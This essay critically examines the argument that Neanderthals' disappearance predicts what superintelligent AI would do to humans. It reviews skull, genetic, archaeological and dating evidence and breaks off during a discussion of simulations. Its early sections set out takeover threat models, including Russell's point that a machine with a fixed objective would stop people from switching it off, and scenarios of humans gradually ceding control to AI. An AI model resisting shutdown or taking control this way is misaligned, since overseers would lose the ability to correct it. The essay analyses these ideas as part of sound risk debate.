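# The Neanderthal analogy: does the replacement of Neanderthals by modern humans tell us what smarter AI would do to us?

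## The argument and the people who make it

The Neanderthal analogy is an argument from prehistory about artificial intelligence (AI). Tens of thousands of years ago, modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) spread into Europe, where another kind of human, the Neanderthals, already lived. The Neanderthals disappeared some thousands of years later. People who use the analogy hold that modern humans prevailed because they were smarter, and that an AI smarter than us could displace us in much the same way.

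Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, gave a short version of the argument in October 2025. He also heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Nobel laureates and celebrities had just signed a call to ban superintelligent AI until experts agree that developers can build it safely, and a radio host asked Tegmark what made such systems threatening. "Because intelligence gives power," he answered in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025). He said that zoos keep tigers in cages even though tigers are stronger than humans, and that modern humans were also smarter than Neanderthals and "that's why things didn't go so well for them."

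That last remark makes two claims about prehistory, one about relative intelligence and one about cause. Specialists dispute both.

### Who the Neanderthals were

Neanderthals (*Homo neanderthalensis*) are named after the Neander Valley in Germany, where the first skull that scientists recognised as Neanderthal was found in the nineteenth century. According to Popular Science's *What Modern Humans Can Learn From The Neanderthals' Extinction*, they were stockier than modern humans, lived in regional groups across Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia, and used tools and fire. *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement* (2018) estimates that they first appeared in Europe around 400,000 years ago. For some 350,000 years they were the only hominins there (hominins are the species on the human branch of the family tree after it split from the chimpanzee branch). Modern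 humans then came out of Africa through the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, and spread through Europe between roughly 50,000 and 35,000 years ago. Neanderthals disappear from the archaeological record at about the same time.

Early *Homo sapiens* had already met Neanderthals in western Eurasia more than 200,000 years ago, according to Pioneer Works' *Close Encounters in the Fourth Dimension*. So Neanderthals survived for well over 100,000 years after our species first arrived, and the analogy is only about the last encounter. Other humans were alive too. Razib Khan, who writes about population genetics, lists the Denisovans of Asia and two small-bodied species, one on the Indonesian island of Flores and one on Luzon in the Philippines, that both seem to have survived until about 50,000 years ago. Neanderthals get most of the attention because archaeologists have far more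 of their bones and tools.

Neanderthals were a sister lineage of modern humans, though they are often mistaken for an earlier stage of our evolution. The anthropologist John Hawks told WNYC Studios that they separated from our African ancestors around 700,000 years ago. The two populations evolved separately for hundreds of thousands of years and interbred when they met again. Many people today therefore carry a little Neanderthal DNA, but the modern humans who entered Europe did not descend from the people they found there. The interbreeding makes "extinction" a loaded word. "Disappearance" is safer where the cause is in dispute, since it covers any end of the Neanderthals as a distinct population, whether they died out or the newcomers absorbed them.

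### How others make the comparison

Tegmark's colleague Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, makes the same comparison near the end of his long essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). He wants governments to cap the computing power that goes into AI so that nobody builds a superintelligence. He describes ice-age Europe 40,000 years ago, which he says was the last time our species lived alongside other minds that could talk and make technology. Those minds went extinct, he writes, "wholly or in part due to the efforts of ours." A page later, after raising the prospect that machines will replace humans as the makers of civilisation, he adds, "Ask the neanderthals how that goes."

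Aguirre's "wholly or in part" is more careful than Tegmark's version, and he does not say in that passage that a difference in intelligence decided the outcome. He also describes a gentler route to displacement than the word "extinct" suggests. In his scenario, executives and generals hand decisions to AI because their rivals are doing so, and the advice keeps being good until the humans only click "yes, go ahead". His joke that we may have given the Neanderthals "extra trinkets for a while" fits this scenario, in which people receive real benefits while gradually losing control.

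Tegmark described superintelligence as computers "vastly smarter than us in every way". Aguirre defines it as AI that far surpasses human capabilities in all domains and outperforms human experts even when they pool their knowledge. At a minimum, he asks readers to picture many AI systems, each well beyond the best human expert, running at a hundred times human speed and coordinating superbly. The argument can also be made with a slightly looser definition: AI much more capable than humans at nearly every mental task.

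Tegmark also uses other animals to make this argument. In the Guardian in July 2023 he wrote that smarter species had wiped out less intelligent ones many times, and that humans had already done this to a significant fraction of the species on Earth. His example was the West African black rhinoceros, which could never have guessed why people were killing it. He used the rhino again in the 2025 interview (calling it the "North American" black rhino, evidently a slip), along with lions that cannot understand how a rifle works. When people ask for the exact steps by which AI would defeat us, Tegmark uses these examples to reply that the losing side usually cannot describe the steps, and that being unable to describe them has never protected it.

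Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend, used an older example. In an essay for Time in March 2023, he expected humanity to lose totally against a superhuman intelligence opposed to it, and compared this to, among other things, *Australopithecus* trying to fight *Homo sapiens*. *Australopithecus*, a small-brained African hominin, died out well over a million years before our species existed, so the two never fought. The comparison illustrates how wide a gap Yudkowsky expects, but it isn't evidence. The Neanderthal case is different because Neanderthals and modern humans did live on the same continent, and the Neanderthals disappeared.

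Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, set out this reasoning in his book *Robot* in the late 1990s, before the current wave of AI. The passage became widely known when *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) reprinted it in Wired. "Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors," Moravec wrote. His example was South America, which was once cut off from North America and full of marsupials, including pouched counterparts of rats, deer and tigers. When the isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals came south and, by his account, eliminated nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He thought superior robots would do the same to us in a completely free market.

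Moravec's northern mammals had "slightly more effective metabolisms and reproductive and nervous systems", so intelligence was only one of several slight advantages. He also supplied a mechanism, which the one-line versions of the argument leave out. Even if nobody wishes us harm, robot industries competing with one another for matter, energy and space bid up their prices until biological humans cannot afford to live. Moravec added that governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output and using the proceeds to support people.

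Moravec was not much troubled by this prospect. In his synopsis of the book, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he granted that robots could "displace us from existence" rather quickly, but he regarded them as our "mind children" and thought we should give them every advantage and then bow out. Tegmark and Aguirre make a similar forecast but draw the opposite lesson. The species comparison is at most an argument about what would happen, and it doesn't settle whether that would be a catastrophe or a succession.

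### Gorillas and second species

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, bases his analogy on a living animal, the gorilla. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, in a passage that Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* reproduces, he notes that around ten million years ago the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. He writes of gorillas today, "Their species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow." His "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that also contains much more intelligent machines. He had already used the analogy in a 2017 TED talk, which VoiceTube transcribes, where he imagined gorillas meeting to discuss whether their ancestors' move was a good idea and concluding that it was terrible.

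Russell poses the gorilla problem as a question, and he uses the gorillas to show what it is like to be on the weaker side, not to prove that we would end up there. His reasons for worry come from how engineers build AI. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on the book, he argues that the standard method gives a machine a fixed objective, that people cannot specify such an objective completely and correctly, and that a capable enough machine will prevent anyone from switching it off, simply because it cannot reach its objective once it is off.

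The same article addresses an objection to the word "smarter" that matters for Neanderthals too. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, had argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than we do, even for strings of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning we could not call ourselves smarter than chimpanzees. Yet they survive at our discretion. This is a good reply to Kelly, since one side can be ahead overall, in whatever abilities bring control, without being ahead in everything. But it relies on knowing who ended up in control. For Neanderthals that would be circular, because a difference in intelligence is supposed to explain why modern humans outlasted them. Evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent therefore has to come from something other than their disappearance.

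Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gave the most explicit version of the general case in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). He called it the second species argument. Humans control more of the world than any other species does because our intelligence lets us run complex societies and use advanced technology. If we build something better than us at those tasks, and it does not want to obey us, we become the second most powerful species on Earth. Ngo broke this into four claims: that we will build AIs much more intelligent than ourselves, that they will be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals, that those goals will conflict with ours, and that such AIs would therefore gain control of humanity's future. The Neanderthal analogy leaves the claims about agency and goals unstated because both parties are human, and everyone takes it for granted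 that humans act for themselves and want some of the same things.

One reason to use Neanderthals, rather than gorillas or an abstract argument, is that Neanderthals were nearly our equals. The gorilla comparison is easy to answer. Gorillas have no language or technology and humans have both, so perhaps we are past some threshold that makes us much harder to displace. But Neanderthals made tools and controlled fire, and they still died out. If a small advantage in intelligence was enough to cause that, then having a civilisation is less reassuring than it seems.

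In the Neanderthal analogy, the side that was replaced did not create its rival. Russell uses gorillas because their ancestors started the line that led to us, as we would be starting a line of machines. Neanderthals did not give rise to modern humans, who evolved separately in Africa. One could stretch the comparison to fit Neanderthals, since the ancient population from which they and modern humans descend did produce *Homo sapiens*, much as an ancient ape produced both gorillas and people. But no gorilla or Neanderthal designed its rival or could have decided against having one, whereas AI developers choose what they train and whether to train it. In The World interview, Tegmark compares superintelligence to an alien invasion, which doesn't fit something we would have to build first, but he then says that we can decline it, as we declined human cloning.

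### The argument in four premises

None of these authors writes the Neanderthal analogy out in full. It needs something like the following:

1. Modern humans were more intelligent than Neanderthals.
2. That difference is why the Neanderthals disappeared.
3. The pattern is general: when smarter agents meet less intelligent ones, the smarter tend to displace or dominate them.
4. Superintelligence would stand to us as modern humans stood to Neanderthals.

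If all four hold, we should expect superintelligence to displace or dominate us.

Either of the two historical premises could be wrong on its own. Modern humans might have been smarter but prevailed through numbers, disease or luck. Some archaeologists also reject the idea that the two groups differed in cognition or technology at all. *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement* notes that this line of research supports explanations based on chance.

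The generalisation rests on more than the Neanderthal case. The human population has grown from perhaps a few hundred thousand 70,000 years ago to more than eight billion, and people have settled every continent by adapting each environment to themselves. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) describes this record, then challenges the usual inference that general intelligence is a lasting evolutionary advantage. The decline of tigers and rhinos also supports the generalisation, so it could hold even if the Neanderthals turned out to be a bad example. The analogy would then add nothing to the older comparisons with animals.

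The argument depends most on the premise that superintelligence would stand to us as we stood to Neanderthals, yet short versions give this premise the least attention. It includes most of what Ngo spells out, namely that the AI acts on its own account and that its goals conflict with ours. Critics of the analogy mostly dispute this premise.

"Displace or dominate" also covers both extinction and loss of control, in which humans survive but no longer decide what happens to them. Tegmark's examples mix the two, pairing the living tigers in the zoo with the extinct Neanderthals. Russell's question and Ngo's conclusion concern control. So does the core of Aguirre's essay, where he writes that a superintelligence might or might not treat us well, "but the future would belong to it, not us." Moravec expected humans to have a comfortable retirement and then go extinct.

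The Neanderthal case is more relevant to some of these outcomes than to others. Neanderthals ceased to exist as a people, and there is no sign that modern humans ever governed them, kept them or decided their fate as a matter of policy, so their disappearance is evidence about extinction or absorption. Gorillas are a closer precedent for a world in which humans survive under the management of machines, because they have lost control of their future but still exist.

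## Evidence from skulls, genes and tools: were Neanderthals less intelligent?

We can't test Neanderthals' intelligence, so the analogy's first premise, that modern humans were smarter, rests on indirect evidence. The belief is older than most of that evidence. In 1857, before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the German anatomist Hermann Schaaffhausen examined the Neander Valley skull and placed it at a "low stage of development", according to ScienceAlert.

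### Skulls

Brains rot, but the braincase preserves their outline. Researchers study this outline with endocasts, which are casts, now usually digital, of the space inside the braincase. Endocasts give a good measure of total brain size, and those of Neanderthals are slightly larger than ours on average. The dispute is about shape. Neanderthals had longer, lower skulls than modern humans, and many researchers took this as a sign of weaker language, planning or memory.

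The brain's folds leave only very faint marks on the bone, so an endocast has no clear borders between brain regions, and researchers have to estimate where they were. In *Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy*, Kochiyama, Ogihara and colleagues (2018) did this with MRI scans of 1,185 living adults, which they averaged into one standard brain within one standard endocast. A computer then calculated how to deform that endocast to match each of eight fossil skulls, four Neanderthal and four early modern human. Applying the same deformation to the standard brain gave an estimated brain for each fossil, with labelled regions whose volumes the team could measure.

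They tested the method on living people by predicting each brain from its endocast alone, and the predicted surface was off by less than 2 mm on average. But for Neanderthals, the method assumes that their brains filled their skulls the way ours do, and it would miss any reorganisation of the brain that left the skull unchanged.

The clearest difference was in the cerebellum, which lies at the back of the brain, below the much larger cerebrum. It helps control movement and also plays a part in language and working memory. Its average volume was similar in all three groups, at 149 cubic centimetres in Neanderthals, 153 in early modern humans and 149 in living people. But Neanderthals had a larger cerebrum, so their ratio of cerebellum to cerebrum was lower, at 0.127 against 0.135 for early modern humans. The team found no difference between Neanderthals and living people in the shape of the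 frontal regions, which most people associate with planning.

Four skulls per group is weak evidence for this. Among the eight skulls, the ratio calculated from the volumes that Kochiyama and colleagues list is highest in one Neanderthal, Amud 1 from Israel (0.140), and lowest in another, from Forbes' Quarry in Gibraltar (0.116). The team also had to fill in missing parts of the Neanderthal skulls by warping other Neanderthal skulls to fit, so the four are not fully independent.

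The evidence linking the cerebellum to intelligence is weaker still. Among 1,095 living adults, those with a larger cerebellum for their head size did somewhat better on tests of attention, mental flexibility, language and memory. The strongest of these links, with attention and inhibition, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13, so cerebellar size accounted for less than 2% of the variation in scores. Kochiyama and colleagues concluded that the difference "might have contributed" to the replacement of Neanderthals.

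Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues (2026), in *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*, compared these differences with those among people alive today. They applied the same kind of mapping to MRI scans of people from the United States and China. News reports put each sample at either 100 people (Live Science, *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests*) or 200 (Bowkett, 2026, *Cavemen who died 40,000 years ago were just as smart as humans*). In 9 of 13 brain regions, the two samples differed from each other by more than Neanderthals had differed from early modern humans in the earlier work.

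Anyone who thinks the Neanderthal differences mattered for cognition and evolution has to say the same about similar differences between living populations. Experts generally reject that claim about living populations, so they have no good reason to accept it about Neanderthals.

Schoenemann and colleagues also estimated that the anatomy would predict a gap of 0.14 standard deviations (SD) or less between the two groups' average abilities. The SD measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average. The predicted gap is small because brain volume correlates only weakly with test scores. If a region's size correlates with a score at 0.1, a difference of one SD in size predicts a difference of only 0.1 SD in the score.

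If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a gap of 0.14 standard deviations means the curves overlap by about 94%. A random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. (For an effect size *d*, the overlap is 2Φ(−*d*/2) and the chance of outscoring is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point.) On an IQ scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points, the gap would be about two points.

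Naomichi Ogihara, one of the researchers on the 2018 study, accepts that interbreeding played a part in the Neanderthals' disappearance but thinks a complete explanation also needs a cognitive gap, however small. Scientific American's *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers* reports his reasoning that a slight average difference in thinking or behaviour between the two groups could add up over many generations.

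This is right as a point about evolution, and one way it could work is that small differences in averages become larger, in relative terms, at the extremes of a bell curve. With a gap of 0.14 SD, about 3.1% of the higher group would exceed a threshold that only 2.3% of the lower group exceeds, which is nearly 40% more. That might matter if a few exceptional people make most inventions, although a population 40% larger would have just as many such people with no difference in ability. The gap would also have to be a selective advantage, leaving those who had it with more surviving descendants, and neither the skulls nor the test scores show that it was. Schoenemann and colleagues grant that small differences can have evolutionary consequences, but doubt that this one had time to matter, because Neanderthals disappeared fairly soon after modern humans arrived.

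The 0.14 figure is a ceiling only on the gap that brain volumes predict, so it is weaker support for Neanderthal intelligence than some headlines suggested. The true gap could be larger. If brain volume reveals so little about ability, two groups with similar volumes could still differ in ability because of wiring or chemistry that skulls don't preserve. Schoenemann goes further than his data when he says of Neanderthals, "I don't think we would detect a difference if they were around today." But he and his colleagues have greatly weakened the argument from skull shape, which was long one of the main reasons to believe in a gap.

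### Genes

DNA might provide evidence about Neanderthal brains that skulls can't. According to *What Are the Human-Specific Aspects of Neocortex Development?*, a little under 100 single changes in the building blocks of proteins separate all or nearly all living people from Neanderthals and their Asian relatives, the Denisovans. There are also around 30,000 differences in DNA that does not code for proteins. To study one of these changes, biologists can edit the archaic version into human stem cells and grow the cells into organoids, small clumps of tissue that imitate early brain development.

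The best-known candidate is a gene called TKTL1. Pinson and colleagues compared the archaic and modern versions in organoids, in animals and in brain tissue. The modern version went with more basal radial glia, a type of stem cell that produces neurons in the growing cortex, and with more neurons. They suggested that the change had helped our frontal lobes to expand. (This fits poorly with the 2018 skull study, which found no difference in frontal shape, although a brain could pack more neurons into the same outline.)

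Some living people carry the archaic version, which allows a more direct test. In *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues (2025) searched the DNA of about 455,000 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. They checked 37 positions where earlier researchers had believed every living person carried the modern version. At 17 of these, they found carriers of the archaic version, 103 people in all.

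TKTL1 was not on that list, because geneticists already knew of a few exceptions, but Molz and colleagues checked it too and found 62 carriers of the archaic version. The five with usable brain scans had frontal lobes mostly in the middle half of the range for 2,145 comparable non-carriers, although the organoid results would have predicted clear reductions. The team also had education records for 30 carriers, nine of them men. TKTL1 is on the X chromosome, so these men had no modern copy to compensate, yet four of them had a degree.

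Five scans and nine men can't rule out a small effect, but they are evidence against a large one, and the claim about TKTL1 attracted attention because the effect looked large. Molz and colleagues give two reasons why the laboratory results might mislead. Organoids reproduce only part of human brain development, and a human gene placed in another species' brain tissue may behave oddly because its surroundings are different.

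A second gene, NOVA1, has had a similar history. *Unraveling Human Brain Development and Evolution Using Organoid Models* recounts that researchers put the archaic version into human stem cells and got smaller organoids with a rougher surface, slower growth and more dying cells. *Efficient high-precision homology-directed repair-dependent genome editing by HDRobust* (2023) repeated the change with a more accurate editing technique. The number of copies of NOVA1 was abnormal in 69% of the cell lines edited with the original technique and 3% of those edited with the new one. Organoids grown from the more accurately edited cells had normal size and shape, so faulty editing may explain at least part of the first result.

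The modern human version of NOVA1 may still have an effect. Tajima, Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, gave mice this version and found that their calls changed. That is weak evidence about whether Neanderthals could talk as we do, and other genetic work suggests that they had much of what speech requires. In a study published in April 2026, Jacob Michaelson and his team found that modern humans share genomic innovations for complex language with Neanderthals, according to University of Iowa Health Care (2026).

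Geneticists can also study the Neanderthal DNA that living people inherited through interbreeding. In November 2026 Hugo Zeberg and Svante Pääbo reported on a deletion of four DNA letters, found in all five Neanderthals with high-quality genomes and in many people in Europe and Southwest Asia. *Four missing letters of Neanderthal DNA* (Anthropology & Primatology, 2026) explains that each copy goes with about 0.85 cubic centimetres less tissue in the occipital lobe, the visual region at the back of the brain. Zeberg and Pääbo found no link to intelligence. *The Surprising Upside of Having a Little Neanderthal DNA* (National Geographic, 2026) points out that Neanderthals themselves had larger occipital lobes than we do, so a prediction from this variant alone would wrongly make theirs smaller.

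The inherited variants are not a fair sample of Neanderthal DNA, however, because natural selection has had more than 40,000 years to remove the harmful ones. *Effects of introgressed Neanderthal alleles on present-day brain morphology*, a preprint from April 2026, finds that genome "deserts", stretches where living people have almost no Neanderthal DNA, have a disproportionate share of effects on the brain. A defender of the first premise could reasonably suspect that some important cognitive differences lie there. This is a good reason to keep looking, but it isn't evidence that the modern versions made people smarter, since selection could have removed Neanderthal variants for many other reasons, including poor compatibility with the rest of a modern genome.

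### Tools and behaviour

Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks reviewed the archaeological evidence of Neanderthal behaviour in PLOS ONE in 2014, comparing Neanderthals with modern humans of the same period. The period matters because Neanderthal tools look poor beside those that modern humans made tens of thousands of years later, but so do the tools of earlier modern humans. Villa and Roebroeks found signs that the two groups had similar social networks and a similar capacity for innovation. "The evidence for cognitive inferiority is simply not there," Villa said in a statement quoted by The Scientist. According to Yeager's *Neandertals' inferiority to early humans questioned*, Neanderthals may have used specialised bone tools and worn ornaments such as feathers. Villa and Roebroeks thought that interbreeding and assimilation might explain why Neanderthals disappeared.

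Thomas Wynn, Karenleigh Overmann and Frederick Coolidge replied in 2016 with *The false dichotomy: a refutation of the Neandertal indistinguishability claim*. They argued that Neanderthals need not have been either just like us or inferior. The two groups could have thought differently, in ways that natural selection acted on. They cited differences in skull shape and in how much evidence of certain behaviours each group left behind. Wynn and Coolidge had earlier proposed, from the archaeology, that Neanderthals had less working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

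They are right that failing to find signs of inferiority in tools and bones does not establish equality, and a gap of 0.14 SD would certainly not show up in stone tools. But the 2026 brain study has weakened their argument from skulls. The claim that Neanderthals were "different" also supports the Neanderthal analogy less than it may seem to, because the analogy requires modern humans to have been smarter.

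Since that exchange, the list of Neanderthal accomplishments has grown. ScienceAlert mentions making fire with tools, diving for shells, making glue and tailoring clothes, and Smithsonian magazine's *Did Homo Sapiens Really Outsmart Neanderthals?* adds a "fat factory". Such finds establish a minimum level of ability, since at least some Neanderthals must have been able to learn each technique. The absence of a technique from a site is much harder to interpret. It could mean that nobody there was capable of it, that nobody had thought of it yet, that the group had no use for it, or that the one family that knew how had died.

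### Individual ability and accumulated culture

A tool reflects both what its maker learned from other people and what the maker could work out alone. People had no electric motors in 1700 and many in 2000, for example, because knowledge had accumulated, not because brains had changed. This matters for the first premise because "smarter" can refer to individual ability or to the knowledge a population has built up and passes on, and archaeology shows the second much more directly.

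Two skulls in the 2018 study, Qafzeh 9 and Skhul 5, belonged to modern humans who lived in what is now Israel roughly 90,000 to 135,000 years ago. Their ratios of cerebellum to cerebrum, about 0.137 and 0.139, were as high as that of people today. Yet the people at Qafzeh made Mousterian tools, the same broad kind that Neanderthals made, and Neanderthals survived for tens of thousands of years more. If a larger relative cerebellum gave modern humans a decisive advantage, it took that long to show. The simpler explanation is that the later changes were mostly in what people knew, how many of them there were and how their groups kept in touch, although a genetic change that left no mark on the skull remains possible.

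Schoenemann and colleagues attribute the replacement to population size and interbreeding, "possibly as a result of some kinds of cultural differences", and not to innate ability. A defender of the analogy could accept this and restate the first premise to say that modern humans, as a population, had more effective knowledge and organisation. This version is more plausible than Tegmark's remark that we were smarter, and it is close to Ngo's second species argument, which is about running complex societies and using advanced technology. But it gives up the idea that better brains caused the replacement, and it needs evidence that modern humans' culture and numbers gave them an advantage when the two populations met.

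## Evidence from dates, ancient DNA and simulations: why did Neanderthals disappear?

The analogy's second premise is that modern humans replaced the Neanderthals because they were more intelligent or, in a weaker version, because of their culture or numbers. Both versions require the two populations to have met, or at least competed for the same land, so it matters when each lived in Europe.

### Dates and overlap

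*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) cites a probable date of 41,000 to 39,000 years ago for the disappearance, though a few Neanderthals may have survived in the Urals until 34,000 to 31,000 years ago. Estimates of how long they shared Europe with modern humans vary more. Some researchers argue for only 5,000 to 6,000 years, and others assume at least 10,000 to 15,000. They disagree partly about where to start counting. Modern humans had spread through Eurasia by about 45,000 years ago, but archaeologists have also reported an incursion at Mandrin, in France, 54,000 years ago. If the overlap ended 40,000 years ago, it lasted 5,000 years counting from the later date, or 14,000 counting from Mandrin.

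Bones of this age are also hard to date. Radiocarbon dating measures how much carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, is left in a sample. Half of what remains decays every 5,730 years, so a 43,000-year-old bone has about 0.55% of its original carbon-14 left. If 0.5% of the carbon in the sample is modern contamination, the bone will look less than 38,000 years old.

*Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely dating error at Goyet, a cave in Belgium. One Neanderthal bone was radiocarbon dated to 37,000 to 36,000 years ago, but varnish on the bone probably made it seem too young. Its mitochondrial DNA, a small part of the genome that children inherit only from their mothers, was identical to that of another individual from the cave dated to 43,000 to 42,000 years ago, so the two probably lived at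 about the same time. Errors like this make Neanderthals seem to have survived longer than they did, which makes their overlap with modern humans look longer too.

Better dates would still not show what caused the disappearance. Modern humans arrived at about the time Neanderthals vanished, which is suggestive but doesn't establish a cause, as RexMolón notes in *Extinción de los neandertales*. Rueda (2026) reports in *Por qué desaparecieron los neandertales* that Europe's ecosystems also became much less productive between 45,000 and 40,000 years ago, while modern humans were spreading, with less vegetation and more scattered herds. Fotiadou and colleagues estimate from DNA that the breeding population of Neanderthals fell sharply from about 45,000 years ago and reached its lowest point about 42,000 years ago. That timing fits a decline caused by modern humans, by hunger or by both.

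Neanderthals and modern humans may never have met in some regions. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (2025) simulated both populations in Spain and Portugal, and TerraDaily reports that in most runs they did not overlap enough in space and time to interact. In the model, severe cold spells cut Neanderthal numbers substantially but caused extinction only where the population was already fragile. The model assumes that the two populations affected each other only weakly, so its results can't rule out strong competition. But if Neanderthals died out in Iberia before modern humans arrived, no advantage of modern humans, intellectual or otherwise, explains their extinction there.

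### The DNA of the last Neanderthals

Some explanations don't involve modern humans. Vaesen and colleagues proposed in 2019 that Neanderthal groups were so small and isolated that inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and bad luck with births, deaths and sex ratios could have pushed them below the number needed to survive. If that is right, the second premise is false, because Neanderthals would have died out anyway.

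Ancient DNA offers a partial test, and two studies from 2026 seem at first to give opposite results. Fotiadou and colleagues compared ten new mitochondrial genomes with 49 earlier sequences. Before about 57,000 years ago, Neanderthals belonged to several maternal lineages. Nearly all later Neanderthals, from Spain to the Caucasus, belonged to a single lineage that began to branch about 65,000 years ago (plausible range 76,000 to 56,000). The team infers that Neanderthals had retreated to a refuge in southwestern France and that the survivors' descendants then repopulated the continent. *Late Neanderthals in Europe originated from a single population*, from the Heidelberg Academy of Sciences and Humanities, quotes team member Cosimo Posth calling late Neanderthals "a very homogeneous group" and adds that low diversity and isolation may have contributed to their extinction.

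In June 2026 a team led by the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology in Leipzig published in *Nature* an analysis of DNA from 27 Neanderthals from ten sites in Belgium and France. Mediavilla's *New DNA study of Neanderthals bolsters suspicions of human-driven extinction* (2026) reports that these populations were more diverse and better connected than researchers had thought. According to Agencia SINC's *Los últimos neandertales del noroeste de Europa tenían mayor variabilidad genética*, the finding casts doubt on genetic deterioration as a main cause of the extinction.

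The two results are compatible. Mitochondrial DNA records a single line of descent, from mother to mother, so a whole population can share a fairly recent maternal ancestor while the rest of its genome stays varied. Fotiadou and colleagues also found that the Neanderthals at Goyet differed from one another about as much as those across the whole main branch did. One would expect this if groups exchanged members, or if the lineage spread so fast that no region had time to become distinct. (Goyet is an odd sample, however. The bones there are probably the remains of selective cannibalism, so they may not represent a normal local population.)

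Some Neanderthals were much more isolated. In *Long genetic and social isolation in Neanderthals before their extinction*, Slimak and colleagues (2024) based their case for isolation on Thorin, a Neanderthal who lived at Mandrin about 50,000 years ago and whose mitochondrial DNA belongs with that of much older Neanderthals. So we can't infer from the good connections among Neanderthals in Belgium and northern France that those in the Rhône valley were well connected, let alone those in the Caucasus.

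The Nature study makes it less likely that bad genes caused the Neanderthals of the north-west to disappear, and more likely that something external did, which is how El País presents the result in its headline. But every outside cause becomes more likely, including climate and disease, and the DNA doesn't show what advantage modern humans had, if any.

### Interbreeding and genetic dilution

Neanderthals and modern humans had children together many times. Early modern humans contributed DNA to Neanderthals as early as 250,000 to 200,000 years ago, and much later Neanderthals contributed DNA to the ancestors of today's non-Africans. For that DNA to reach us, some children of mixed parentage must have grown up, had children of their own and belonged to communities with living descendants. We can't tell from the DNA whether the two groups were on good terms. We also can't work out directly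 from the small share of Neanderthal DNA in people today how many Neanderthals joined modern human groups, because natural selection removed some of that DNA and later migrations diluted the rest.

Modern humans could have absorbed the Neanderthals through interbreeding. Suppose that modern human genes replace 0.5% of the genes in a Neanderthal population each generation, and that a generation lasts 25 years, as in the simulations in *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe*. After *n* generations, the share of Neanderthal genes left is 0.995 to the power *n*. This is about 5% after 15,000 years, or 600 generations, and about 34% after 5,400 years, or 216 generations. Slow mixing can make a population genetically unrecognisable, but at this rate it would take longer than the shortest estimates of the overlap between the two groups.

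Amadei and colleagues developed a fuller version, with many Neanderthal tribes of constant size and an inexhaustible supply of modern humans. At regular intervals, some modern humans replace an equal number of residents in the tribes. Neither group has a selective advantage. If newcomers make up a fraction χ of the breeding population each time, the Neanderthal share of the copies of any given gene after *j* rounds is (1 − χ)^*j*.

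Amadei and colleagues count the replacement as nearly complete when 99% of people carry two modern human copies of a given genetic marker, so that about 0.5% of all copies are still Neanderthal. If newcomers make up a fraction χ of the population in each round, this takes roughly ln(0.005)/ln(1 − χ) rounds. With 8% newcomers, that is about 64 rounds, or 9,500 years if the rounds are 150 years apart. With 0.8%, it is about 660 rounds, or 33,000 years if they are 50 years apart. They conclude that newcomers of 0.8% to 8% per round could have produced the replacement in 10,000 to 30,000 years.

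By the same formula, even a 5,500-year overlap would be enough if newcomers made up almost 5% of the breeding population every 50 years. The genomes of late Neanderthals are a harder problem for this model. A Neanderthal from Vindija cave in Croatia, who lived about 40,000 years ago, had only about 2% modern human ancestry, less than one from the Altai Mountains of Siberia who lived some 80,000 years earlier. If modern human genes had been building up steadily, the later individual should have had far more of them.

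Amadei and colleagues reply that mixing was probably uneven. They suggest that by 40,000 years ago most of the population had already changed through mixing, and that the people geneticists still recognise as Neanderthals came from the few communities that had not mixed. This could be true, but it makes the model difficult to test with the genomes we have, since any unmixed late Neanderthal can count as an exception. DNA from heavily mixed communities in the last few thousand years before the disappearance would support this explanation, and such DNA should not be rare if most Neanderthals lived in those communities.

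They don't claim that dilution was the only cause, and they note that any selection against Neanderthal genes would have made it faster. The model also assumes that modern humans were far more numerous. They cite estimates of only a few thousand Neanderthals and a modern human population ten to a hundred times larger. A population that much larger can absorb the smaller one even if its members are no cleverer, but the model doesn't explain why modern humans were more numerous.

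### Simulations of the encounter

Marco Vidal-Cordasco, Guillermo Rodríguez-Gómez and Ana Belén Marín-Arroyo tried to separate the effects of climate and modern humans in a study published in Science Advances in November 2026. They used an agent-based model, a computer simulation that shows the overall outcome when many individuals or groups follow simple rules. The team drew on climate simulations and records of animal remains from archaeological and fossil sites, covering Europe from 55,000 to 27,000 years ago in 1,000-year steps. They used these to estimate plant growth, the mass of herbivores it supported and the pressure from competing predators, and then how many people each area could feed. Simulated populations then grew, moved, interacted and survived or died out.

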